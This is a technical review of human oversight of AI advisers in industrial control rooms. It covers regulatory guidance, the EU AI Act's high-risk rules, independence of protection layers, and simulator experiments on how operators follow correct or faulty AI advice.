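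The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. When the AI only advises, they suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When the AI acts on the controls, they warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices, and they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in. Infrastructure operators should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output may become before they do so. Safety procedures and incident plans should also cover the new ways a plant can fail once it includes an AI system.

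Models also drift, losing accuracy when the plant changes or when they receive data that their training did not cover. The agencies therefore want operators to log inputs and outputs, watch for anomalies and revalidate the model regularly. They also ask plants to compare the expected number of false warnings with the number of real faults, a ratio that a vendor's accuracy figure does not give.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand and may misread the AI's output. They propose training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong. Operators could also ask for the reasoning behind an output, although the agencies leave open whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

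This advice is sensible but hard to test, because the agencies give no minimum time for a human decision and no target success rate for a supervising operator. Some of it also suits slow decisions better than fast ones. Their worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. A change-approval procedure works well for a recommendation to replace a bearing next month, but it is too slow when a tank will take in air within ten minutes. For that case the plant needs the older rules, which specify response times and require drills.

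### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

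The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to plant control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU product safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators fixed these dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards, so companies should not expect a further delay.

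A system on the market before the duties take effect for it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a private utility could install a new copy of an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without bringing it under Article 14.

The infrastructure category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A refinery or a formaldehyde plant therefore falls outside it, although AI in its equipment could still be covered through product law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, adds that the authorities must have designated the company using the system as a critical entity.

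Within these sectors, the system must also be a safety component. The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Tools used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience or similar matters are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page show how fine the line between high-risk and other AI systems can be. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. The Commission does not class a system that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage as high-risk, because it only gives staff there more options and a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning leaves out two cases. An operator may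 respond to a false warning by switching loads and cause trouble that way. The system may also miss a real fault, and the operator may take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Having a person involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the same draft. But whether an adviser's failure "endangers" anyone depends partly on how often the operator catches it. A provider who argues that its advice is harmless because an operator checks it is in effect claiming that the operator is an independent layer of protection.

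### Is an operator who relies on the AI still independent?

LOPA multiplies failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Engineers protect that assumption by separating hardware. An AI adviser can link the alarm and the failed control loop through the operator, even if they share no hardware.

Suppose the tank has the separate alarm sensor that the independence test requires. The control sensor sticks at a normal reading, the nitrogen stops, and the alarm correctly sounds. The operator consults the AI aid, which reads the control sensor through the historian, shows a normal pressure and suggests that the alarm is false. The hardware meets every item on the checklist, but the stuck sensor still affects the operator's decision through the aid.

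There is nonetheless a reasonable case for keeping the credit. The alarm still sounds whatever the AI calculates, and operators still have the written response. They have always used fallible displays and colleagues' opinions, and the rules allow for one failure in ten. Operators may also reject a recommendation that makes no sense, because they can use evidence the AI lacks, such as a field operator's report or the sound of a pump. A good aid could make the credit better justified by shortening a diagnosis that now takes too long. It might also compare the two pressure sensors and show that they disagree.

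A small calculation shows how far this argument reaches. Let w be the probability that the AI gives wrong advice during an upset, c the probability that the operator rejects the wrong advice and acts correctly, and e the probability that the operator fails even with good advice. Then

P(failure) = w(1 − c) + (1 − w)e.

The table uses an e of 0.05 and the invented tank figures from above. The last column gives the average interval between implosions. The company's limit is one implosion in 10,000 years.

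| Case | w | c | P(failure) | One implosion in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely wrong, operator always follows | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 10,000 years |
| Rarely wrong, half of errors caught | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 14,000 years |
| Often wrong, half of errors caught | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 7,000 years |
| Often wrong, one error in five caught | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 5,000 years |
| Fault misleads the AI, half of errors caught | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2,000 years |

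If the AI is wrong in only one upset in twenty, an operator who follows it blindly still earns the tenfold credit. This is the strongest point in favour, but it depends on w, the AI's error rate, staying low during upsets. Accuracy measured in normal running does not establish this, because upsets are rare in the training data and the event that starts an upset may also corrupt the data the AI reads. In the last row it always does, and the operator's credit falls from a factor of ten to a factor of two.

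Two further objections do not depend on these numbers. The first is that if the operator started the trouble by carrying out a move the AI proposed, that action is the initiating event, and the analyst should not also count the same operator, consulting the same AI, as the protection layer against it. The second is auditability. Drills test a particular operator response under particular conditions, and a model update can change the AI's advice overnight, so earlier drills may no longer show how the operator will behave.

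The agencies' guidance comes closest to addressing the problem. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend too much on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, which means a low c in the formula. They recommend checking against other sensors, which raises c only if those sensors do not also feed the AI and the operator has time to look at them.

On balance, these arguments favour keeping the tenfold credit for an operator whose alarm and written response would work with the AI switched off, and who does not wait for the AI before starting. If the operator needs the AI to interpret the alarm, the two form a single layer, and the plant has to justify a failure probability for the pair. In both cases, an AI warning followed by an ordinary alarm does not count as two layers, because both rely on the same person.

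Closed-loop mode further weakens the case for crediting the operator. The AI is then part of the control system, its errors can start the scenario, and the operator is supposed to catch them from outside that system. At the Nanjing plant, an alarm sounded before the production limit was reached, but recovery took longer than the process allowed, so the operator's response would have failed the time requirement even if the alarm had been fully independent.

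A plant can measure c directly by adding wrong advice to its drills. If operators overcome the wrong advice in 29 consecutive drills, the plant has good grounds for claiming the full 0.1 even when the AI is wrong, by the same calculation as for the ordinary credit. If they fail in a third of the drills, it has grounds for claiming a factor of about three.

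## Simulator experiments with sound AI advice

Operators can fail even when the advice is right, because they overlook it, misread it or act on it too late. The 5 per cent probability of such a failure in the calculation of the operator's credit was invented, as was the response time in the timing examples. The formaldehyde plant experiment provides some measurements. Researchers compared people with and without an AI aid that gave mostly correct recommendations.

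### The plant, the volunteers and the faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up, in which each participant worked at three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed diagram of one section, and a support display with trends and the alarm list. The plant had 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant. The 92 volunteers, 25 years old on average, came mostly from the Politecnico di Torino and included some doctoral students and professors. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then did three runs of 15 to 18 minutes while wearing an eye tracker and a smartwatch.

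The researchers formed four groups of 23, and each group had one more kind of support than the one before it.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The papers call the step from group 1 to group 2 "alarm rationalisation". In industry, the term means reviewing every alarm to decide whether it is needed and how urgent it is. In the simulator, the visible change was that alarms appeared in red, orange or yellow.

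Every participant met the same faults in the same order. The first was the loss of automatic pressure control in the methanol tank, and the second was the loss of the main nitrogen supply. The third was harder because participants could not fix it from the control room. The cooling-water control between the heat recovery section and the absorber failed, and so did its manual control. The participant had to call a supervisor, who would send someone into the plant. Until the run ended at 18 minutes, the participant also had to keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting a different cooling temperature. This fault came with an alarm flood.

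In the first two faults, a participant succeeded if the tank pressure was normal or rising at the end and the plant had not shut down. In the third, the participant failed if the reactor's highest temperature alarm went off.

### How the aid finds a fault and proposes an action

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains the aid in detail. Its main part is an influence diagram, a network of variables linked by probabilities, to which the designers add the decisions open to the operator and the cost of each possible outcome. For the tank, the mass of nitrogen and the volume it fills determine the pressure, which determines the chance of an implosion or explosion. The designers put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars.

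The aid detects a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together. For two readings, e1 and e2, it calculates

conflict = ln( P(e1) × P(e2) / P(e1 and e2) ).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and the flow is low 3.5 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 3.3 per cent of the time. They occur together only 0.95 per cent of the time, because automatic mode normally keeps the flow up. The conflict is ln(0.033 / 0.0095), or about 1.2. Any value above zero indicates an anomaly.

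The aid then adds a possible fault to the calculation to see whether it explains the readings. Suppose the flow control has failed 1 per cent of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.86 per cent of the time. The conflict becomes ln(0.033 × 0.01 / 0.0086), about −3.3. The negative value means the fault accounts for the readings, so the aid reports the fault.

To choose an action, the aid works out the expected value of each option a:

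expected value of a = Σ U(a, h) × P(h given the readings),

where h runs over the possible outcomes and U is the value, or the negative cost, of each. It looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and recommends the option with the highest expected value.

The influence diagram handles flows and pressures as ranges and gives its advice as a range, because exact values would make its probability tables too large to compute. In the first fault, it recommended switching the valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement learning agent, which had learned by trial and error, then chose a value. The designers trained a separate agent for each job, penalising it for every deviation of the process from its target. Here the agent proposed 5.6, and the operator saw that value because it was inside the range. If it had proposed 8, the operator would have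 seen only the range. This check protects the operator from an extreme value from the agent, but not from a mistake in the influence diagram, which sets the range.

Even this sound advice was sometimes wrong at first. In the second fault, the aid first diagnosed a fault in the control valve. Ten seconds later the flow was still low, so it changed its diagnosis to the main supply and recommended the backup, which takes two minutes to start, and a slower pump in the meantime. In the third fault, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not work, and then recommended calling the supervisor.

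The designers also built the aid for these particular faults. It was not feasible to model the whole process for the third fault, so they made a smaller model of that scenario. The experiment therefore tests what people do with a correct diagnosis, and provides little evidence of how often such an aid would diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

### Quicker reactions to two of the three faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared a group that had the aid with a group that did not, and analysed the times of 21 people in each. The table gives mean times in seconds from the start of the fault, with standard deviations in brackets. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the aid had no effect.

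| Fault | Measure | Without aid | With aid | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reaction: nitrogen valve to manual | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.01 |
| First | Response: last adjustment of the valve | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Second | Reaction: nitrogen valve to manual | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.01 |
| Second | Response: switch to the backup supply | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.01 |
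| Third | Reaction: cooling water to manual | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| Third | "Response" | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

In the first two faults, people with the aid first acted about three minutes sooner. The aid can recognise a fault before the alarm sounds, so the gain combines an earlier warning with a quicker diagnosis, and the published times do not separate the two. In the first fault, people with the aid then spent longer adjusting the flow, so their last adjustment came only 80 seconds sooner, a difference that could be chance.

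The aid also made reaction times more variable relative to their mean. Without it, reaction times for the first fault were close together, presumably because most people waited for the alarm. With the aid, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. If the times are roughly lognormal, these figures imply that σ rose from about 0.17 to 0.96 for the first fault and from 0.29 to 1.0 for the second. The HCR/ORE assumption that σ stays the same fails badly here.

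The same rough fit puts the median reaction to the first fault at 272 seconds without the aid and 68 seconds with it. The benefit nearly disappears among the slowest 5% of reactions, which would take more than about 360 seconds without the aid and 330 with it. For the slowest 1%, the thresholds are 400 seconds without the aid and 630 with it, so the aided reactions are slower. A sample of 21 people is too small to estimate the tail of the curve reliably, so these last figures are only indicative.

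The results for the third fault are harder to interpret. Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a rank-based test, which suits skewed data, and found no significant difference in reaction time. A standard test on the published averages would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the aid may have helped somewhat, mostly by preventing very slow reactions. However, the reaction time measured how quickly people switched the cooling water to manual, which could not solve the problem because the manual control had also failed.

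The "response time" for the third fault also means something different from the others. In their 2025 analysis of the four groups, Amazu and colleagues define it as survival time, the time a participant kept the reactor under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so a higher figure is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues present the 680 seconds of the group with the aid as part of its better performance. But if they used the same definition, which seems likely from the size of the figures, people with the aid lost control nearly two minutes earlier on average than those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

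### One experiment behind several papers

The two groups in the 2024 comparison are almost certainly groups 3 and 4 of the larger study. Both had procedures on screen, but only one had the aid. Mietkiewicz and colleagues mostly call them groups 1 and 2, but label them G3 and G4 in the table of workload tests. Their photograph of a participant with the aid also appears in the description of the full design, labelled G4.

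The two papers also report similar statistics. The four-group analysis again compares groups 3 and 4 with 21 people in each. The p-values for reaction time in the third fault are 0.14 in one paper and 0.15 in the other. For response time, they are 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08 in the earlier paper and 0.075, 0 and 0.06 in the later one.

A third analysis, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), draws on the same people. It compares 23 participants without the aid and 25 with it, using the same two displays. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report 23 and 25, but Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47, and the full design has 23 in every group. The papers do not explain the difference. Because they all draw on the same forty or so volunteers, they are not separate confirmations that the aid speeds people up.

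Abbas and colleagues cite one independent result consistent with theirs. In a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, 32 graduate students used a system designed to help nuclear operators find the right procedure for an abnormal situation. Errors and decision time both fell by 25 per cent. The system followed fixed rules, and the participants were again students.

### Lower awareness on one measure, lower frustration on another

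The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. During each run, a researcher asked participants three questions and scored their answers from 1 to 5 (the Situation Present Assessment Method). After the run, participants filled in a questionnaire about how complex and changeable the situation had seemed and how well they had understood it (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique).

On the questionnaire, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the ten items. On the three live questions, people with the aid scored significantly lower overall, and lower on the first and third questions. They suggest that people who had to work through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

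Part of that drop may come from differences in the questions. In the first question, people without the aid had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while people with the aid had to say what its suggestion was about. In the second, those without the aid explained the alarm and those with it explained the suggestion. Only the third question, about what would now change in the plant and why, was the same for everyone. If the published categories follow the order of the questions, as their names suggest, the group with the aid scored lower on this one too, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the aid reduced understanding.

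Some doubt remains even about the third question, because the researchers who scored the answers knew who had the aid. They also usually asked the questions in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, when many people with the aid had already dealt with the first two faults and may have had little left to explain.

The paper by Abbas and colleagues contradicts itself about the aid's effect on situation awareness. Its abstract and conclusion report an increase, while its results and discussion report a decrease. Among participants who had the aid, those who followed its values most closely scored higher on the live questions. But two of those questions were about the aid's suggestion, so anyone who had read the suggestion carefully would score well.

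Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with the aid. The overall index did not differ significantly (p = 0.59 on one test and 0.21 on another). Mietkiewicz and colleagues nonetheless report "a noticeable reduction in workload", citing the frustration score and a lower heart rate.

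The workload and heart rate differences are both weak evidence that the aid reduced workload. With seven workload comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value under 0.05 is about 30 per cent if the tests are independent. The heart rate data came from 14 people without the aid and 17 with it. The difference was borderline in one test (p = 0.05) and not significant in the other (p = 0.09), and the analysis did not adjust for differences between people's normal heart rates. Abbas and colleagues found that skin conductance, which usually rises with stress, was higher in the group with the aid. The aid may well have made the task less frustrating, but the experiment does not show that it reduced workload.

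### What each kind of support added

The 2025 analysis by Amazu and colleagues covers 87 of the 92 participants. It compares each group with the next, which separates the effect of the aid from the effects of coloured alarms and on-screen procedures.

Coloured alarms made little difference in the first two faults but helped considerably in the third, which had an alarm flood. In that fault, group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer. Moving the procedures from paper to screen had a much smaller effect. It shortened the response in the first fault and led people to acknowledge fewer alarms in the third, but it did not significantly change the failure rate in any fault.

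The aid had its clearest effects in the first two faults. People reacted and recovered sooner, and set off fewer alarms because they acted before the upset had spread. In the second fault, they also scored significantly better on the researchers' scale of outcomes. But the failure rate did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 in any of the three faults.

The two papers' "overall performance" ratings can hide this. For the first two faults, they grade each person by ranking their recovery time against everyone else's. The fastest quarter counts as optimal, the next quarter as good and the slower half as poor. A group that recovers faster will always look better on this scale, even if every person in both groups kept the tank safe. The researchers also defined accuracy as a squared error, where zero is a perfect score, so the six missing values they filled in with zeros count as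 perfect.

To estimate how often each group succeeded, Amazu and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to the logs. A logistic regression adds up weighted factors to give a probability. The table gives the estimated probability of success.

| Fault | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (aid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
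| First | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Second | Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Third | Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Third | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The models rank the groups differently for the third fault. The Bayesian network puts the group with the aid below both group 2, which used paper procedures, and group 3, while the regression puts the aided group first. This is probably because the regression gives the group number a single weight, so it can hardly describe a gain from one group to the next followed by a loss. The Bayesian network can, and its figures better fit the significant gain from group 1 to group 2. Amazu and colleagues also use the network to reach their main conclusion, that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best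 in the hardest fault. However, with about 21 people in each group, the gap between 0.36 and 0.31 amounts to one person.

### Which behaviour predicted failure

The same two models show which log data distinguished successful runs from failures. The researchers focused on data that an ordinary control system records, such as action times, alarms, and the displays an operator opens, so that a plant could use the same data to spot a struggling operator.

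Both models predicted failure fairly well. The Bayesian network was right in 89.5 per cent of runs and predicted 78 per cent of the failures. The regression was right in 86 per cent of runs and predicted 71 per cent of the failures. About 28 per cent of runs ended in failure, so a model that always predicted success would be right about 72 per cent of the time.

The number of alarms and the fault were the strongest predictors in both models. The number of diagrams opened and the response time contributed less. A person's group mattered in the regression but hardly at all in the Bayesian network. Reaction time, the measure that the aid had improved most, was not a useful predictor in either model.

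The experiment contained few cases in which a faster reaction could have prevented an accident. In the first fault, nearly everyone succeeded, so even slow starters had enough time. In the third, switching to manual quickly achieved nothing.

Some of the predictors are nearly the same as the outcome. A run that is going wrong sets off more alarms, so a high alarm count partly reflects failure. In the third fault, the response time measures how long the reactor stayed under control. The models also used totals for the whole run, whereas predictions in a control room would have to use data from the first few minutes.

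When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires, self-rated situation awareness became the strongest predictor of failure, and higher workload was associated with failure. But participants filled in both questionnaires after the run, when many knew how it had gone. The questions asked during the run, which had shown the loss of awareness with the aid, did not help predict failure.

Abbas and colleagues tried to predict failure as it developed. They trained a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a few unseen states produce a sequence of observations, on second-by-second records of the plant, the alarms and the participants' actions during the third fault. One of the model's three states appeared only in runs that ended in failure, often well before the end, and they report an accuracy of 95.8 per cent. They do not describe testing the model on participants whose data were left out of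 training. Its inputs also include the state of the plant, so it may be detecting a rise in reactor temperature as much as an operator in difficulty.

### How people used the advice

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) includes observers' notes that help explain why response times varied so widely. Several participants did not notice the aid's suggestion at first, and others failed to solve the problem because they skipped steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure, which is also how the researchers think such an aid is best used.

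The aid gave a short version of the steps, and the procedure on the same screen gave a longer one. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the aid. These participants spent time checking but did not save time from the diagnosis.

Eye tracking showed that, during the critical alarm, people with the aid looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues also compared six people from this group in detail. Those with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures, and the person with the least relied on the aid. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but it would matter in a working control room, where everybody has experience.

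In the alarm flood, the advice became hard to carry out because the recommended cooling temperature kept swinging up and down, and participants had to copy each new value by hand while alarms kept arriving. They followed the recommended values less closely than in the earlier phase. The supervisor had told them to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none did. Abbas and colleagues think that their proposed approval mode would suit a task like this, and that the agent should also allow for a human delay. The agent had learned on a plant that applied its settings immediately, so its advice suited automatic control but changed too fast for a person to follow.

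### What students, short runs and good advice cannot show

Most of the volunteers had never run a plant. The aid supplied knowledge they lacked, so experienced operators might gain less from it. They might also use it better, because they could judge a recommendation quickly. The experiment cannot show which is the case, and all the papers that discuss its limits recommend trials with real operators.

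The runs also differed from a real shift because a fault occurred one minute into each run and every participant was expecting it. Nobody had spent hours watching a steady plant, answered a string of false alarms or reached the end of a night shift. An hour of use was also too short to show whether people lose their manual skill or come to trust the aid more over months. Because everyone met the faults in the same order, fatigue may have contributed to the poor results on the third fault, along with its difficulty.

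The groups were too small to support a claim about safety. Even if all 21 people with an aid had handled a fault successfully, the result would show only that the failure probability was below 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is not enough to justify the tenfold credit, which in any case applies to trained staff. In the second fault, where the Bayesian network estimates a 0.91 probability of success with the aid, the data are consistent both with an operator who earns the credit and with one who falls well short of it.

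Finally, the aid's advice was nearly always worth following. Every run contained a fault, so participants never saw a false alarm, and the aid's two wrong first suggestions were followed by better ones. Someone who follows correct advice without understanding the plant can still get a good result, so the lower scores on the live questions did not visibly harm performance. It would take other experiments to show how that loss of understanding affects performance when the advice is wrong.

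## Experiments in which the advice or the automation is wrong

In the formaldehyde experiment, people with a good aid acted sooner but seemed to understand less of what was happening. To find out what harm this does when the aid fails, researchers have built errors into the aids. They mostly do this in simulators, where they know the right answer and can record what each person looked at.

Operators can make two kinds of error with a faulty aid. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as cutting the nitrogen to the methanol tank because the aid has misread the pressure. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning, such as leaving the nitrogen alone while the screen shows the pressure falling. Stein's (2026) conference paper on nuclear safety reviews, *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, traces both errors to the habit of using automation instead of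 looking for information. People take the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well, although the aid may just be unable to detect the fault.

An operator can check a wrong recommendation, but when the automation misses a fault, the operator gets no cue and finds the problem only by scanning the plant.

### A simulator that records every check

A research group in Berlin studied both errors with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule that resembles a small process plant. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. An alarm then sounds, and the operator has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes.

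Tank levels, flows and trends stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each appears for ten seconds. The log therefore records which readings the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but the hardest faults also require the operator to intervene in the system and watch the effect.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment with 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked by hand. Two groups had aids in advisory mode, one that named the fault and one that also listed the actions to take. The last group had an aid in approval mode, which carried out the repair and the interim control once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect and that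 they should check each diagnosis. The aid was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the nineteenth.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students who worked by hand misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not hard to identify, and the aid's diagnosis caused most of the errors. In the earlier calculation of the operator's credit, c is the chance that the operator overcomes wrong advice. For these students, c was at most 0.57. If a fault always misleads the AI, an operator who performs like them reduces the accident frequency by a factor of little more than two.

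The aid still helped on average. Aided students chose the right repair almost every time the diagnosis was correct, while those working by hand were right about 91 per cent of the time. Over all 19 faults, the aided students therefore ordered a wrong repair in roughly 2 per cent of cases, against 9 per cent by hand. At these rates, the aid would stop being useful only if it were wrong about more than one fault in five (0.09 / 0.43 = 0.21). However, a wrong repair in AutoCAMS only loses time and the operator can try again, whereas a plant may not allow a second attempt.

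Commission errors did not clearly differ between modes of operation. In groups of 14 students, six followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also listed actions, and five in approval mode, but the groups are too small to rank the modes. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulator experiment on icing in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the condition.

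Approval mode did have other drawbacks in AutoCAMS. Students in the approval group accepted diagnoses in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 in the two advisory groups, and they more often skipped the test interventions on the hardest faults. When everyone went back to working by hand, the advisory groups controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while the approval group did slightly worse.

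### What people did before accepting a wrong diagnosis

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not check it. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted it.

A second experiment, with 88 engineering students and the approval-mode aid, tested whether people had taken in the readings they opened. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings they had checked and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

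- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason.

Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall the readings. Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people keep checking routinely but stop paying attention to the result. Deliberately overruling contrary evidence, as the term "automation bias" may suggest, was the rarest pattern, although 11 cases are too few to give reliable proportions.

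Plants might rely on a control system to log whether the operator opened the right trend before accepting a recommendation. This result weakens that safeguard, because four of these students would have appeared in the log as having checked. Asking the operator to state the reading would test whether they had seen it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe the same 88 people in *Misuse of automation*, so their paper does not independently confirm the finding. They add that 20 to 75 per cent of participants in the group's earlier AutoCAMS experiments followed the first wrong diagnosis. That range is too wide to justify a single failure probability, even for one simulator and one kind of participant.

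### When the aid misses a fault

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students for omission errors and later excluded one. During training, the diagnostic aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students. The others saw it work perfectly and were only told that it might fail. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth, so no alarm sounded.

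Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The latter group had also looked at more readings while nothing seemed to be wrong, about 19 a minute against 14. Each group had only ten or eleven people, but the difference in percentages is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

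When the aid missed another fault later on, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent failing to notice it. The first group had learned from a single missed fault what it had not learned from the warning. In a plant, however, the first fault that an aid misses may cause an accident.

At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had missed at least two faults for every student, but this did not make them doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which students saw wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not scan the system more while the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed, not the whole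 aid.

### Automated procedures in nuclear control rooms

For the NRC's *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) put 31 people with no nuclear experience in a simulated control room and had them follow an emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power. Each played one reactor operator in a crew of three, with researchers in the other two roles. The automation worked in approval mode, meaning it evaluated each step, for example whether a valve was shut, and the participant accepted or rejected the result. The researchers made the automation wrong on six of the 45 steps in each run.

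Participants caught more errors than the AutoCAMS students. On the 17 steps that required a look at one instrument or control, they were right 94 per cent of the time. The automation was wrong on two of these steps, so accepting every output would have scored 88 per cent. Even if every mistake was an acceptance of a wrong output, participants rejected just over half of the wrong ones. On the 20 steps for changing the reactor's power, again with two errors, they were right 97 per cent of the time, so they rejected at least 73 per cent of the wrong outputs. Only these minimums can be calculated, because Watkins and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the steps where the automation was wrong.

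The errors in the NRC study were probably easier to catch than those in AutoCAMS because they were easier to check. The automation marked the relevant instrument or the area around it, so participants could check it at a glance. A wrong power recommendation was a number above a limit that participants already knew. In AutoCAMS, participants had to open several hidden readings and combine them. The NRC participants also met several errors in each run, so most errors were not the first they had seen.

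The NRC report also measures "automation dependence", which was 94 per cent on the checking steps and 97 per cent on the power steps. Watkins and colleagues call these levels very high. However, their formula for these steps adds correct rejections to correct acceptances, so it gives the same figures as accuracy. A participant who accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one would score 100 per cent on "dependence", so the measure cannot show whether people relied on the automation too much.

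The clearest weakness was in a task that the automation did not support, in which participants also had to watch twelve gauges and respond when one fell below 20 per cent. They noticed only 58 per cent of these events. They rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, so they were not overloaded. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the automation left people under-stimulated and poor at staying alert.

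Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, measured this loss of awareness more directly. Twenty students handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture (a leak of reactor coolant into the steam system) using paper procedures, the same procedures on a screen, and computer-based procedures that displayed the relevant readings automatically. The researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked questions about the plant. Both workload and awareness fell as automation increased. With the computer-based procedures, students scored 0.19 lower than with paper on what the plant was doing and 0.18 lower on what it would do next, on a scale where 1 means every answer was correct. All the procedures suited the accident, so the experiment does not show how that loss affects performance when the automation is wrong.

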